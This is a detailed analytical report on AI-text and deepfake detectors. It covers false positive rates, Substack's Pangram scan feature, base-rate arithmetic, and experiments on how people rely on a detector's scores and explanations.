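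A low false positive rate is not enough reason to choose a detector, because a tool that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. In the same study, Turnitin did not give a score of 20% or more to any of the 40 fully AI-generated papers, while Pangram gave them an average score of 86%.

Even knowing a detector's name may not be enough to determine which false positive rate applies. Four of these studies tested a RoBERTa detector, a classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 text. It flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts and 6.6% of the human texts in the RAID benchmark, but 93% of the non-native academics' manuscripts and 95% of Jabarian and Imas's everyday texts. Genre could explain part of this range, but the gap is so wide that the researchers probably also used different versions or settings.

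### When editing counts as AI use

The false positive rate depends most on what counts as a false positive. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) examined 642 abstracts of academic papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

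These flags would be correct under the public policy programme's ban on generative AI, but some universities let students polish their prose with AI. If one in ten rule-abiding students at such a university did this, and Pangram flagged 64% of their essays, it would flag more than 6% of all rule-abiding students, even if it never wrongly flagged an unedited essay.

Karr and colleagues call this kind of editing "guideline-compliant", but that label is too generous. They told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, so it was free to rewrite whole sentences. A student who only has a chatbot correct her spelling would probably face a lower risk of being flagged. The experiment also used published abstracts, not student essays.

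The unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 15% of them and GPTZero 9%. Rates differed widely between fields, with Pangram flagging 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Greater use of AI is a more likely explanation for most of these flags than false alarms. Neither tool flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, which suggests a false positive rate below about 2% in those fields. Karr and colleagues' statement that the detectors behave unevenly across fields could therefore mislead readers into thinking that theologians' prose triggers false alarms.

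Human editing can also change the result. Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after professional editing. The editing company allowed its editors to use AI to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate on the older manuscripts rose from 25% to 32%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 17% to 8%. Having their English checked before submitting could therefore help or hurt honest writers, depending on which detector the reader uses.

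Researchers also count partly AI-written text in different ways. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* classes Pangram's "possibly AI" and "likely AI" labels as "mixed". It counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI when comparing the two tools, which agreed on 88% of 1,000 articles. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a false positive on human text and a false negative on AI text. Each choice suits its study, but the resulting error rates aren't interchangeable.

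### Before applying a published rate

In the admissions study, GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.1% applies to version 3.9 of its model and to "AI" verdicts with high confidence. The figure is for cleaned-up essays of 250 to 500 words by applicants to one public policy programme, and it counts human drafts rewritten by AI as AI text. An admissions office needs to know these conditions before it can use the figure.

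If its own situation differs, the admissions office can measure the rate itself by running the detector on essays from before ChatGPT, which most universities still have. It would need permission to send them to an outside company. If the detector flags none of 500 old essays, the office can say only that the false positive rate is probably below 0.6%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 essays with no flags. The same arithmetic applies to each group of writers, so 300 unflagged essays by non-native speakers would support a claim that the rate for that group is below about 1%.

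The office should keep the test essays so it can test each new version of the detector. Epoch AI points out that companies can update their detectors without notice.

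## Substack's AI scans: percentages shown to ordinary readers

On 21 July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack began offering anyone who reads a post an AI-detection percentage supplied by Pangram. Turnitin shows similar percentages to instructors, who can compare an essay with the student's earlier work and ask questions. Substack readers often know nothing about the writer, and they can unsubscribe or publish an accusation within a minute of seeing the result.

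This evidence is about a text detector in everyday use, but it comes from company statements, press reports and individual writers' trials. It shows several ways to misread a scan, but not how often each happens.

### Scanning, refusing and explaining

Readers can scan posts, comments, replies and notes (short updates in Substack's social feed). The text must be longer than 100 words and published after the feature launched (Axios, *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans*, 2026). On the web, the option is in a menu at the top right of the post (McPhee, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, 2026). The result estimates how much of the text is human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated (Late to the Future, *Substack's AI detector isn't broken*). Only people who request a scan see its result.

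Writers can scan their own drafts, switch off detection for a post before or after publishing it, and report and remove a scan they think is wrong. At first they had to scan a post before switching detection off, but Substack dropped that requirement within days, after writers complained.

Writers can also add a "How I make this" statement, which appears whenever someone scans their work. Substack published some early examples. One writer always writes the first draft and uses AI to edit, mostly for clarity. Another, whose first language isn't English, uses AI the way a native speaker would use a copy editor. A third wrote only "No AI to see here darlings!"

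These statements can give readers information that a detector can't. If AI has reworded every sentence of the second writer's posts, a scan may correctly attribute most of the text to AI. The writer explains in the statement that the ideas are their own, though readers have to take that on trust.

### One verdict for every few hundred words

Pangram intends its percentage to be the share of a text that is AI-generated or AI-assisted. It lists common reasons for an "AI-assisted" result, including using Grammarly, asking a chatbot to smooth out paragraphs, and machine-translating the writer's own words. A text that a person drafted in full can therefore get a high percentage.

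The percentage is also less precise than it looks. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, said the day before the launch that version 3.3 of the detector classified segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, each as a whole. If a 200-word segment contained 50 AI-written words, the detector could label all 200 as AI. Spero said this was not ideal and that he expected major improvements in the next version. Pangram has since released version 4.

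Suppose a 1,000-word post has four segments of 250 words, and the writer has pasted in 240 words from a chatbot. If those words are all in one segment, the score could be 25%, close to the true share of 24%. If the writer has put 60 of them in each segment, the detector could flag all four, and the score would be 100% even though the true share is still 24%.

The newsletter Tech Trenches warns that readers who see 54% will think AI wrote half the text, when the score combines verdicts on separate chunks. "About half" is still a fair reading for a long post with its AI text in a few solid blocks, but it becomes less reliable as posts get shorter and AI and human writing are more finely mixed. A 120-word comment is too short to split into more than one chunk, so its score would almost certainly be 0% or 100%.

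### deBoer's trials

Two days before the launch, the essayist Freddie deBoer published the best-known test of these percentages, *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. Someone had accused him of using AI for a roughly 300-word section of a year-old essay. Pangram rated the section 100% AI with high confidence. deBoer, who says he never uses AI to write or edit, then submitted the whole essay, about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he cut the disputed section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human too.

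He also added 71 words written by ChatGPT to a 239-word paragraph he had written in 2017. ChatGPT had written 23% of the combined text, but the result was 100% AI with high confidence. In dozens of trials with mixed passages, he never got a percentage between 0% and 100%.

Spero's account of the segments in his reply explains the 2017 paragraph. At 310 words, it could fit into a single segment, and the detector gave that segment a single verdict. His reply is less helpful for the disputed section, which by deBoer's account contained no AI text. The surrounding words apparently changed the verdict, possibly because the segment boundaries fell in different places in the full essay and the detector assessed the same sentences with different text around them.

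The results for the section and the essay can't both be accurate shares, because a 300-word AI section would make the essay about 6% AI. deBoer concludes that if Pangram can't measure the share, it should drop the percentage and give a numerical confidence instead. That would suit short texts better, though a Substack reader couldn't tell whether Pangram had calibrated the confidence on a mix of texts like the posts she scans.

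deBoer also tried to write something that Pangram would mistake for AI. It took him about fifteen minutes to produce a hundred words, arguing that free school lunches lead to communism, that Pangram rated 100% AI. Spero compared this to putting a gun-shaped object in a bag to set off an airport scanner. A deliberate imitation doesn't reveal how often honest writers get flagged, so Spero is right to keep it separate from the false positive rate. But deBoer is also right that the detector responds to style, and that some people write in that style without trying to. How many do so is a question for tests on ordinary human writing.

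### What "100% AI" suggests

According to deBoer, "many, many people" take "100% AI" to mean that Pangram is 100% sure. Some published explanations contain the same mistake. In *Substack Adds AI Detector to Flag Bot-Written Posts*, Torres (2026) tells readers to expect a result such as "74% likely AI-generated". In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?*, Zieminski (2026) calls the figure an "AI probability score".

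A score of 74% on Substack means that the detector attributed about three-quarters of the text to AI or AI assistance. A reader who takes the figure as a chance will think there is about a one-in-four chance that a person wrote the post. This mistake is especially hard to notice at 100%, which can naturally be read as either "all of it" or "certainly". People make the opposite mistake with rain forecasts, where they read a chance as a share.

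The same 100% can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. For a 5,000-word essay, it means the detector flagged all of its roughly 15 to 33 segments, while for a short comment it may mean the detector flagged only one. Spero acknowledged that the essay's result carries much more weight and said he was still thinking about how to communicate that. Zieminski got 100% AI scores for two transcripts of people speaking in meetings, 52 and 65 words long. Substack's 100-word minimum would have excluded both, but Pangram's own site accepts texts as short as 50 words.

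Removing the percentage doesn't solve this problem. Pangram also offers a browser extension that puts a "Human", "AI-Assisted" or "AI" badge on posts as people scroll through Substack, X, LinkedIn, Reddit and Medium. *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less* describes Watkins's week of using it. He saw a red "AI" badge on a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies. He had to open the full report to find that the detector's confidence was low and that Marcus seemed to be quoting someone. The extension also labelled the first post of a thread "AI", but Pangram rated the thread "Human" when Watkins pasted in all of it at once.

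Some readers may also conclude that no person stands behind a text rated 100% AI. Monica Hebert, who writes on Substack with AI tools, objects that a detector can't show who had the original thought, lived the experience or rejected the first version. Her objection would hold even if the detector were always right, because it concerns what people conclude from the result.

### "AI detection unavailable"

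When a writer switches off detection, readers who try to scan the post see "AI detection unavailable". Tech Trenches calls this "its own kind of verdict", and Late to the Future compares it to a lawyer announcing that his client will stay silent.

Whether the notice is evidence of AI use depends on who switches detection off. In Pangram's browsing data, about 22% of Substack posts were AI-generated or AI-assisted. At that rate, 220 of every 1,000 posts contain AI text and 780 don't. If writers switch off detection for 10% of the posts in each group, 22% of the "unavailable" posts contain AI text, the same share as on the whole platform, so the notice is not evidence of AI use. If they switch it off for 30% of the posts with AI text and 10% of the rest, the notice appears on 66 posts with AI text and 78 without. The notice is then moderate evidence of AI use, but most of the posts that carry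 it are still human-written.

The notice would be stronger evidence of AI use if honest writers left detection on to avoid suspicion. If they switched it off for only 2% of their posts, about 16 human posts would carry the notice, compared with 66 containing AI text, and a reader who suspected the writer would be right about four times in five. Substack hasn't published the figures needed to tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

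Writers have other reasons to refuse scans. In *Why I won’t be using Pangram AI scoring*, Smiley objects to possible bias against certain groups of writers. She also objects to how Pangram is paid, which she reports is by the number of items Substack has it scan. A commenter on a post by Cravotta plans to disable detection on every essay she publishes. Readers can infer little about any particular essay from a blanket refusal like that, but they would have more reason to wonder about a writer who allowed scans of 40 posts and blocked the 41st.

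### A million human texts

Pangram claims a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for the version that Substack launched with. At that rate, if readers scanned a million human-written texts, they would see about 100 false flags, each on a named writer's work. deBoer cites a higher company figure of 0.19% for general text, which would mean about 1,900 false flags.

How far a reader can trust a single flag also depends on the base rate, the share of posts that are AI-generated. Pangram's browser extension provides a rough estimate. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports that the extension checked 1,002,627 posts its users came across on five platforms between April and June 2026. The detector rated 13.8% of them AI-generated. For posts of more than 250 words, The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives rates of 41%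 on LinkedIn, 29% on X and 10% on Substack.

The table applies these rates to 100,000 longer posts on each platform. The last column shows the results if the false positive rate were 100 times the rate Pangram claims.

| Platform | Posts flagged as fully AI | Wrong flags if the false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 | Wrong flags if it is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 41,000 | about 6 (1 flag in 7,000) | about 600 (1 in 70) |
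| X | 29,000 | about 7 (1 in 4,000) | about 700 (1 in 40) |
| Substack | 10,000 | about 9 (1 in 1,100) | about 900 (1 in 11) |

At Pangram's claimed rate, nearly every flag on all three platforms would be correct. At the higher rate, most would still be correct, but about one in 11 flags on Substack would be wrong.

Pangram also produced the flags in the second column, so these figures can't confirm its accuracy. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human posts would flag 10,000 of 100,000 Substack posts even if people had written them all. Tests on older human writing, including the admissions study, make such a high rate very unlikely for essays. Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* found no false flags among 278 student responses from before ChatGPT.

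The detector's accuracy on short social posts is less certain. Watkins believes that at least three of the "AI" badges he saw in his week were wrong. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, he would have had to scroll past about 30,000 human-written posts to expect three. Either he misjudged some of the writers or the detector wrongly flags short posts more often than that. Jabarian and Imas's sample, which included short reviews, was far too small to confirm a rate that low.

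Tests on old writing could also understate the false positive rate for new human posts if people have started to write more like the chatbots they use every day. Pangram's human training texts end in 2021, and the company acknowledges that language drifts.

Another weakness of the browsing data is that they come from people who installed an AI detector and agreed to share their results. Spero told 404 Media that the figures are probably a "lower bound" because these users are more likely to block accounts that post AI text (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). These users may also follow more technology writers than most readers do, which could instead make the figures too high.

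Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) doesn't provide an independent check either, because it relied on Open Pangram, a publicly downloadable detector from the same company. Fortune (2026) reports that 10% of the web pages Pew collected in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with about 2% five years earlier. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so much of that 2% may be false alarms. If the error rate has stayed the same, up to a fifth of the pages flagged in 2026 could be false alarms too. Anyone who quotes "1 in 10,000" should therefore check which of the company's detectors produced the result.

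### Scanning the posts that look suspicious

The extension checks every long enough post that its users scroll past, while Substack's readers choose what to scan. Many will choose posts that already look machine-written. This raises the share of scanned posts that are machine-written, which should make a flag more reliable. But it can make a flag less reliable if the human-written posts that readers find suspicious are also the ones the detector wrongly flags.

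Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 Substack posts are AI-generated, and readers scan only the 15,000 posts they find suspicious, of which 6,000 are AI-generated and 9,000 are human-written. AI posts then make up 40% of scanned posts, compared with 10% of all posts. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the detector catches every AI post it checks and wrongly flags 1 in 100 human posts. If it checked all 90,000 human posts, it would wrongly flag 900.

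If those 900 errors are spread evenly over the human posts, only 90 are in the group that readers scan, so about 1.5% of the flags they see are wrong, compared with 8% if they had scanned everything. But smooth, formulaic writing may both make readers suspicious and trigger the detector. In the extreme case, all 900 errors are among the 9,000 suspicious human posts. Readers then see 6,000 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, so 13% are wrong. At Pangram's claimed error rate, only about one flag in 670 would be wrong even in the extreme case.

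A reader who thinks a post sounds like AI and then sees the detector agree is likely to be overconfident. She feels that she has two pieces of evidence, but if she and the detector both reacted to the same smooth sentences, she has little more than one.

Someone with a grudge can also keep scanning a writer's work until the detector flags something. deBoer estimates that he has published 1,200 posts since ChatGPT came out, with about 15 paragraphs each. At the advertised false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 11% if an opponent scans whole posts and 83% if they scan all 18,000 paragraphs separately. The paragraph figure could be higher, because the advertised rate doesn't apply to such short texts. Substack's button doesn't scan posts from before the launch, but anyone can paste them into Pangram's site, where deBoer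 reproduced his accuser's result.

Writers also affect which results readers see. A writer who didn't use AI but gets a false flag on a draft can rewrite it or disable detection, so readers should see fewer false flags than the detector produces. A writer who did use AI can do the same, which makes a clean result less reassuring. Zieminski reports that some writers now make their prose worse on purpose and that some advise each other to add typos, which she says doesn't work.

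### The case for the button and the case against

Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, argued in his announcement that the trouble starts when readers unknowingly give their attention to "something with no human thought on the other end". Many readers agreed. One commenter told Substack, "I'm here every day because I enjoy the HUMAN content." In CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Spero asked why he should read a newsletter that its author hadn't bothered to write. Readers who want human writing can't reliably recognise AI text on their own, so a scan that makes a few errors may still serve them better than guessing.

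404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* quotes critics with two different complaints. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, fears that a single false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Mack Collier, who uses AI openly and refuses to apologise for it, objects to how readers treat a correct result. A more accurate detector would help only with Lemee's complaint. Collier can explain himself in the "How I make this" statement, and even Sam Illingworth, a professor who called the scans a return of the witch hunt, likes that part of the feature.

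Substack told 404 Media that the tools aren't meant to prohibit or penalise AI-assisted writing and "do not impact discovery on the platform", so a high score doesn't make Substack recommend a post less often. This may change, since Best's announcement, according to Tech Trenches, lists ranking among the things the company is considering for later.

A score can also reduce a writer's audience even if the recommendations don't change. With the extension on, Watkins found that he stopped reading posts with a red badge and became highly suspicious of those with a yellow one. He was only one person, and he knew he was testing a tool. A Rutgers study could soon provide better evidence. Its extension, *Social AI Feed Detector*, shows Pangram's verdicts to consenting participants on X and LinkedIn and records how much engagement each post gets.

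### Labels that give a reason

X is testing a different design, in which the platform labels posts automatically. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that Michael O'Herlihy, the company's head of brand safety, showed examples at a conference in New York on 10 November. The labels describe how someone used AI in a post and why the system flagged it. Creators can use the explanation to contest the label, and X can use their objections to train the system.

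People couldn't tell why X's earlier automatic labels appeared. Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (March 2026) describes uploading images from AI services that attach origin metadata and from others that don't. X labeled some of them "Made with AI" and not others, with no consistent connection to the metadata, and users couldn't remove the label.

A specific reason, such as "the background of this image is AI-generated", is clearer than a percentage because readers won't mistake it for a probability and the creator knows exactly what to dispute. But its value depends on the evidence. If X finds a metadata record from an image generator, the label can name that record and others can check it. For plain text, the system may be able to report only that the wording resembles AI writing. That would restate a detector's verdict in words, and readers might find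 it more convincing than a number because it sounds like an explanation.

The two designs also expose writers to different risks. A false flag on Substack reaches only the people who ask for a scan, and the writer can remove it. X shows its label to everyone who sees the post, and Hutchinson expects that people may be less willing to share a labelled one. If X's system were as accurate as Pangram claims to be, it would still mislabel about 100 of every million human-written posts, and the writers would have to contest the labels after readers had seen them.

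## Deepfake detectors: experiments in which people see the machine's probability

A Substack reader who scans a post with an AI detector has usually formed an impression of it before she sees the percentage, which may confirm her impression, change her mind or make no difference. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by asking people for a judgement, then showing them the machine's answer and letting them revise. Some of the clearest experiments of this kind used deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings generated or altered with AI to seem real. Most of the evidence here therefore applies to text by extension, although a few of the studies used written material.

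### Why the evidence comes from pictures

Few studies directly test how people use a text detector's score, and researchers have sometimes had to guess. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) estimated how often the detectors of the time would lead to false accusations. The researchers based their estimates on the assumption, which they didn't test, that a typical educator would accuse a student after a positive or partially positive result, but not after an unclear one.

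*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) came closer. Participants rated the fictitious author of each text, learned that a certain percentage of it "was generated or edited by AI", and then rated the author again. The change in ratings measures how the disclosed percentage affects a writer's reputation. But the study presented the percentage as a fact rather than as a detector's estimate, so participants had no reason to doubt it.

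Deepfake detectors are a reasonable substitute for text detectors because many of them also show a percentage, and their users must also choose between their own impression and the detector's score. The main difference is that the best text detectors now make far fewer errors than the deepfake detectors in these experiments, so users have more reason to follow text detectors.

### Before and after the number

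In 2022 Groh, Epstein, Firestone and Picard published an experiment that measured people's judgements before and after they saw a detector's probability. Participants watched a video and moved a slider between "100% confidence this is not a deepfake" and "100% confidence this is a deepfake". They then saw a model's probability that the video was a deepfake, and could move the slider again. Half of the 54 videos were deepfakes. The model had won a public detection competition and classified 78% of the videos correctly.

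Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed 3,044 of these judgements together with nine other datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. By their estimates, people who saw the machine's answer were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when the machine was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The machines were right 77% of the time, so their advice helped overall.

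Following a wrong answer from a machine is called overreliance, and ignoring a right one is called underreliance. People did both, but underreliance was more common. Applied to 1,000 cases, the averages from the ten datasets look like this:

| First judgement | Cases | Person switched to the machine's answer | Person kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, machine right | 210 | 71 | 139 |
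| Person right, machine wrong | 130 | 26 | 104 |

By switching their answers, people corrected 71 mistakes and introduced 26. They were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, accepting 34% of the machine's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

The datasets mix verdicts, confidence levels and probabilities, so these figures don't show whether a percentage persuades people more than a plain verdict. Berger and colleagues also reduced every answer to one of two options, such as "real" or "fake", so someone who moved the slider from 60% to 95% after seeing the model's probability would count as unchanged. That could be the most important change for an instructor, who might talk to a student over a vague suspicion but make an accusation when nearly certain.

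### Judging first and comparing afterwards

Berger and colleagues propose hiding the machine's answer from the people who judge. One person and the machine judge the case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person, who hasn't seen the machine's answer either, decides between them.

The researchers tested this by recombining judgements that people had already made without advice. The method was more accurate than showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. For deepfakes the gain was 4.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 7.8. The third of participants who were worst at spotting deepfakes gained 8.4 points, while the best third gained 0.9, which could be chance. The method also takes more work, because it needed a second person for 42% of the deepfake judgements.

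But when the machine was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the machine's advice. The second person sided with a wrong machine slightly more than half the time, because people and machines tended to make mistakes on the same cases. The method was more accurate overall only because the machines were usually right.

Whether it would work for essays depends on how well instructors can recognise AI writing. Suppose that each instructor is right with probability *h*, the detector is right with probability *d*, and their errors are independent. The method's accuracy is then

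accuracy = hd + h²(1 − d) + h(1 − h)d

The first term covers cases where the first instructor and the detector are both right. The second covers cases where the detector is wrong but both instructors are right, and the third covers cases where the first instructor is wrong but the second instructor and the detector are right. If instructors are right 60% of the time and the detector 98%, the method is right 83% of the time, so following the detector alone would be far more accurate. If instructors are right 90% of the time, the method is right 98.6% of the time, slightly more often than the detector.

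In one of the ten datasets, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones that paid workers had made up. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the model was right 87% of the time. People who saw the model's verdict were 6.7 points less accurate than the independent method, but people who also saw a statement of the model's accuracy were 6.0 points more accurate than that method. Stating the accuracy therefore seems to have added more than 12 points.

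That is encouraging for anyone designing a detector report, though people had written the fake reviews, so the task wasn't to detect AI. The 87% figure also suited the task unusually well, because half of the reviews in the original collection were fake and the figure came from reviews like those that participants judged. A text detector's published accuracy rarely fits a particular class so closely.

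An instructor could also limit accusations by reading each essay and writing down whether she suspects AI before opening the detector's report. She would act only if her judgement and the report both pointed to AI. In the earlier example of 288 flagged essays, AI wrote 190 and people wrote 98. Suppose she suspects 60% of the AI essays and, like the admissions officers, about a third of the human ones. She would then pursue 114 AI essays and about 33 human ones, and 78% of the cases she pursued would be justified, compared with 66% if she pursued every flag.

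As with Substack scans, the benefit disappears if the smooth prose that causes false flags also makes her suspicious. If she suspected all 98 wrongly flagged essays, only 54% of the cases she pursued would be justified.

Instructors may be able to get better at recognizing AI-written text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Participants began with mistaken ideas about AI writing, such as how rigid its style would be. Those told immediately whether each answer was right got better at the task and at judging their own ability. A real essay is harder to judge because it doesn't come with an AI-written text for comparison, and instructors seldom get that kind of feedback.

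### What people do with a stated error rate

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, tested whether a detector's stated false positive rate changes how people use it. They recruited 400 Americans, of whom 390 completed the study. Participants judged photographs of faces with the help of two fictitious detectors, which labelled each photo "real" or "synthetic" without giving a probability. The researchers told participants that one detector had a false positive rate of 3% and the other 30%, but made half of each detector's verdicts wrong, so any difference in how people treated the two came from the description.

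Before the task, about half the participants read about deepfake kidnapping scams and cyberbullying. The table shows how often each group accepted the detectors' verdicts.

| Participants | Verdict | Stated rate of 3% | Stated rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not read about harms | "Synthetic" | 59% | 53% |
| Did not read about harms | "Real" | 67% | 74% |
| Read about harms | "Synthetic" | 57% | 63% |
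| Read about harms | "Real" | 70% | 72% |

Participants who hadn't read about harms accepted fewer "synthetic" verdicts and more "real" verdicts from the detector with the higher error rate. This was sensible, since a detector that flags many real photos may have a low threshold and so miss few fakes. But participants had to guess this, because nobody had told them how many fakes either detector missed.

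Participants who had read about harms accepted more "synthetic" verdicts from the detector with the higher error rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who worry about deepfakes prefer a tool that gives too many warnings. That explanation is doubtful, because the readings didn't raise participants' concern. At the end of the experiment, those who had read them rated the risk at 4.78 out of 7, and the others at 4.90.

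The instructions also explained the 30% false positive rate incorrectly, as meaning that of 100 photos identified as fake, 30 are actually real. That describes the share of flags that are wrong.

Participants who believed the explanation should have expected 97% of the first detector's flags to be right and 70% of the second's. Unless they had a better way to judge the photos, they should have accepted nearly every flag from both. Participants actually accepted between 53% and 63% of the flags. They trusted neither detector much, rating their trust at 3.75 out of 7 for the first and 3.62 for the second. The instructions may have blurred the difference by saying that both detectors rarely misclassify real images as fake.

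A tenfold difference in the stated error rate changed how often people accepted a flag by only about six percentage points, and in opposite directions in the two groups. Printing "false positive rate: 3%" on a report probably won't be enough to make people use that figure well.

### Scores that stay confident when the tool is wrong

A displayed probability is most useful if it moves towards 50% when the tool is likely to be wrong, because users then know which results to check. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three free online tools by running 90 fake and 60 real images through each. The table gives each tool's average score as a probability that the image was fake.

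| Tool | Fakes caught | Score for fakes it caught | Score for real images it flagged | Score for fakes it missed | Score for real images it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecopyAI | 48% | 88% | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| FaceOnLive | 70% | 95% | 76% | 7% | 4% |
| Bitmind | 52% | 86% | 80% | 24% | 24% |

DecopyAI gave higher scores to the real images it wrongly flagged than to the fakes it caught, but it wrongly flagged only about four images. Rettinger and colleagues write that the other two tools, FaceOnLive and Bitmind, show the same pattern to a lesser degree. In their own averages, however, both tools gave lower scores to the images they wrongly flagged than to the fakes they caught.

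The results for missed fakes are based on many more images. DecopyAI missed about 47 of the 90 fakes and gave those an average score of 4%, almost the same as for real images. Anyone who saw that score would think the picture was almost certainly real. Yet about 47 of the roughly 103 images that DecopyAI classified as real in this test were fake. The share would be much lower in a collection with few fakes, but the score still wouldn't help anyone find the ones DecopyAI missed.

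All three tools missed all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar generator. DecopyAI gave them an average score of 0.05%. A detector can give a near-zero score to a kind of fake it was never trained to recognise, so such a score doesn't show that the tool was suited to the image.

The tools' percentages also measure different things. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive show the probability that the image is fake, while Bitmind shows its confidence in its verdict. A score of 95% from DecopyAI means the image is almost certainly fake, but the same score beside a "real" verdict from Bitmind means the image is almost certainly real. Rettinger and colleagues had to convert Bitmind's scores before comparing the three tools. A journalist who checked an image with two of these tools could easily mistake matching results for conflicting ones, as a teacher might when comparing GPTZero with Pangram.

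The study also supports judging an image before seeing the score. An investigator with law-enforcement experience first examined all 150 images using only the zoom function, and was right about 94% of them. When the investigator and a tool agreed, as they did on 64–77% of images, they were right 97% of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right 83–89% of the time. The investigator noticed faults such as mismatched eyes and missing gaps between teeth. The investigator also used the whole confidence scale to express doubt, whereas DecopyAI gave 133 of the 150 images a score of at most 20% or above 80%.

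Those figures are for one expert and three weak tools. By contrast, a teacher with no training in spotting AI text would usually be wrong to overrule a leading text detector on instinct alone.

### Showing the evidence for a flag

A detector could also show users the evidence and leave the conclusion to them. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents a text detector, TELL, designed to do this. It still gives a score, but also marks passages that look human or machine-written and gives a reason for each. In one text about a network file system, it flagged a sentence that mentions two servers and then describes one of them as the client. An instructor could raise a contradiction like that with a student much more easily than she could discuss a score of "95% AI".

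Creo and Ranganath trained TELL in two stages. They first fine-tuned a language model on about 2,300 marked-up texts, most of which another AI model had annotated. They then had TELL annotate new texts and rewarded it for reaching the right verdict and giving reasons that an AI model rated as credible. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, TELL catches 64% of AI texts in a deliberately varied test set. That was the best result among the 16 detectors they compared, but they left out closed commercial tools.

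Creo and Ranganath had five AI models compare TELL's explanations with human experts' comments on 200 documents, and the models preferred TELL's 72% of the time. They didn't test the explanations on users, and say they couldn't afford a human evaluation. The models' preference is weak evidence that the explanations would help an instructor, because TELL had learned to write reasons that an AI judge rated as credible, and its explanations were longer on average than the experts' comments. Creo and Ranganath also cite research showing that language models favour text written by language models, and warn that explanations can anchor people to a wrong verdict.

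An earlier study did test explanations of text detectors on people, with discouraging results. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) recruited 36 students with a background in computer science. Each student saw a detector's verdicts on one set of documents and then predicted its verdicts on a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and repeated their predictions for the second. If the explanations had shown how the detector worked, the predictions should have improved.

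| Explanation | What it shows | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | the ten most influential words | 74% | 64% |
| SHAP | the influence of every word | 76% | 78% |
| Anchor | a rule, such as "if the text contains this word" | 69% | 70% |

The students rated LIME the most useful, although it was the only method that made their predictions clearly worse. The small gains with SHAP and Anchor could be due to chance.

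A separate test of the three methods suggests why LIME misled them. Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences from human and AI documents, ran the mixtures through the detectors and checked whether the word LIME rated most important came from the type of document that matched the detector's verdict. It did 55% of the time, no better than with random importance scores (57%). The figure for SHAP was 69%. An explanation can seem clear and helpful while pointing to the wrong words. The researchers advise against showing these explanations to untrained users.

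The students were predicting the detector's output, not who wrote the text, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help people judge authorship. The hotel reviews give some indication. People who saw highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews, but no verdict, were roughly 11 to 14 points less accurate than the independent method. Those who saw a verdict with a heatmap were 4 points more accurate than that method, and those who saw a verdict with a random heatmap did about as well as it did. Most of the benefit apparently came from the verdict, and people could make little use of the evidence by itself.

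TELL's written reasons may work better than highlighted words because readers can check some of them. An instructor can confirm, for example, that a sentence about servers contradicts itself. But students also write contradictory sentences. To judge how strongly the contradiction suggests AI authorship, she would need to know how often such contradictions appear in human and AI essays, which TELL's explanation doesn't include.

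## Labelled posts: what people infer about truth and about unlabelled content

People in the deepfake experiments were trying to judge whether a machine had made something. People who see an "AI-generated" label on social media usually want to know whether to believe the post, and they can't learn that from a provenance label. A newspaper can illustrate an accurate report with a generated image, and anyone can put a false caption on a genuine photograph.

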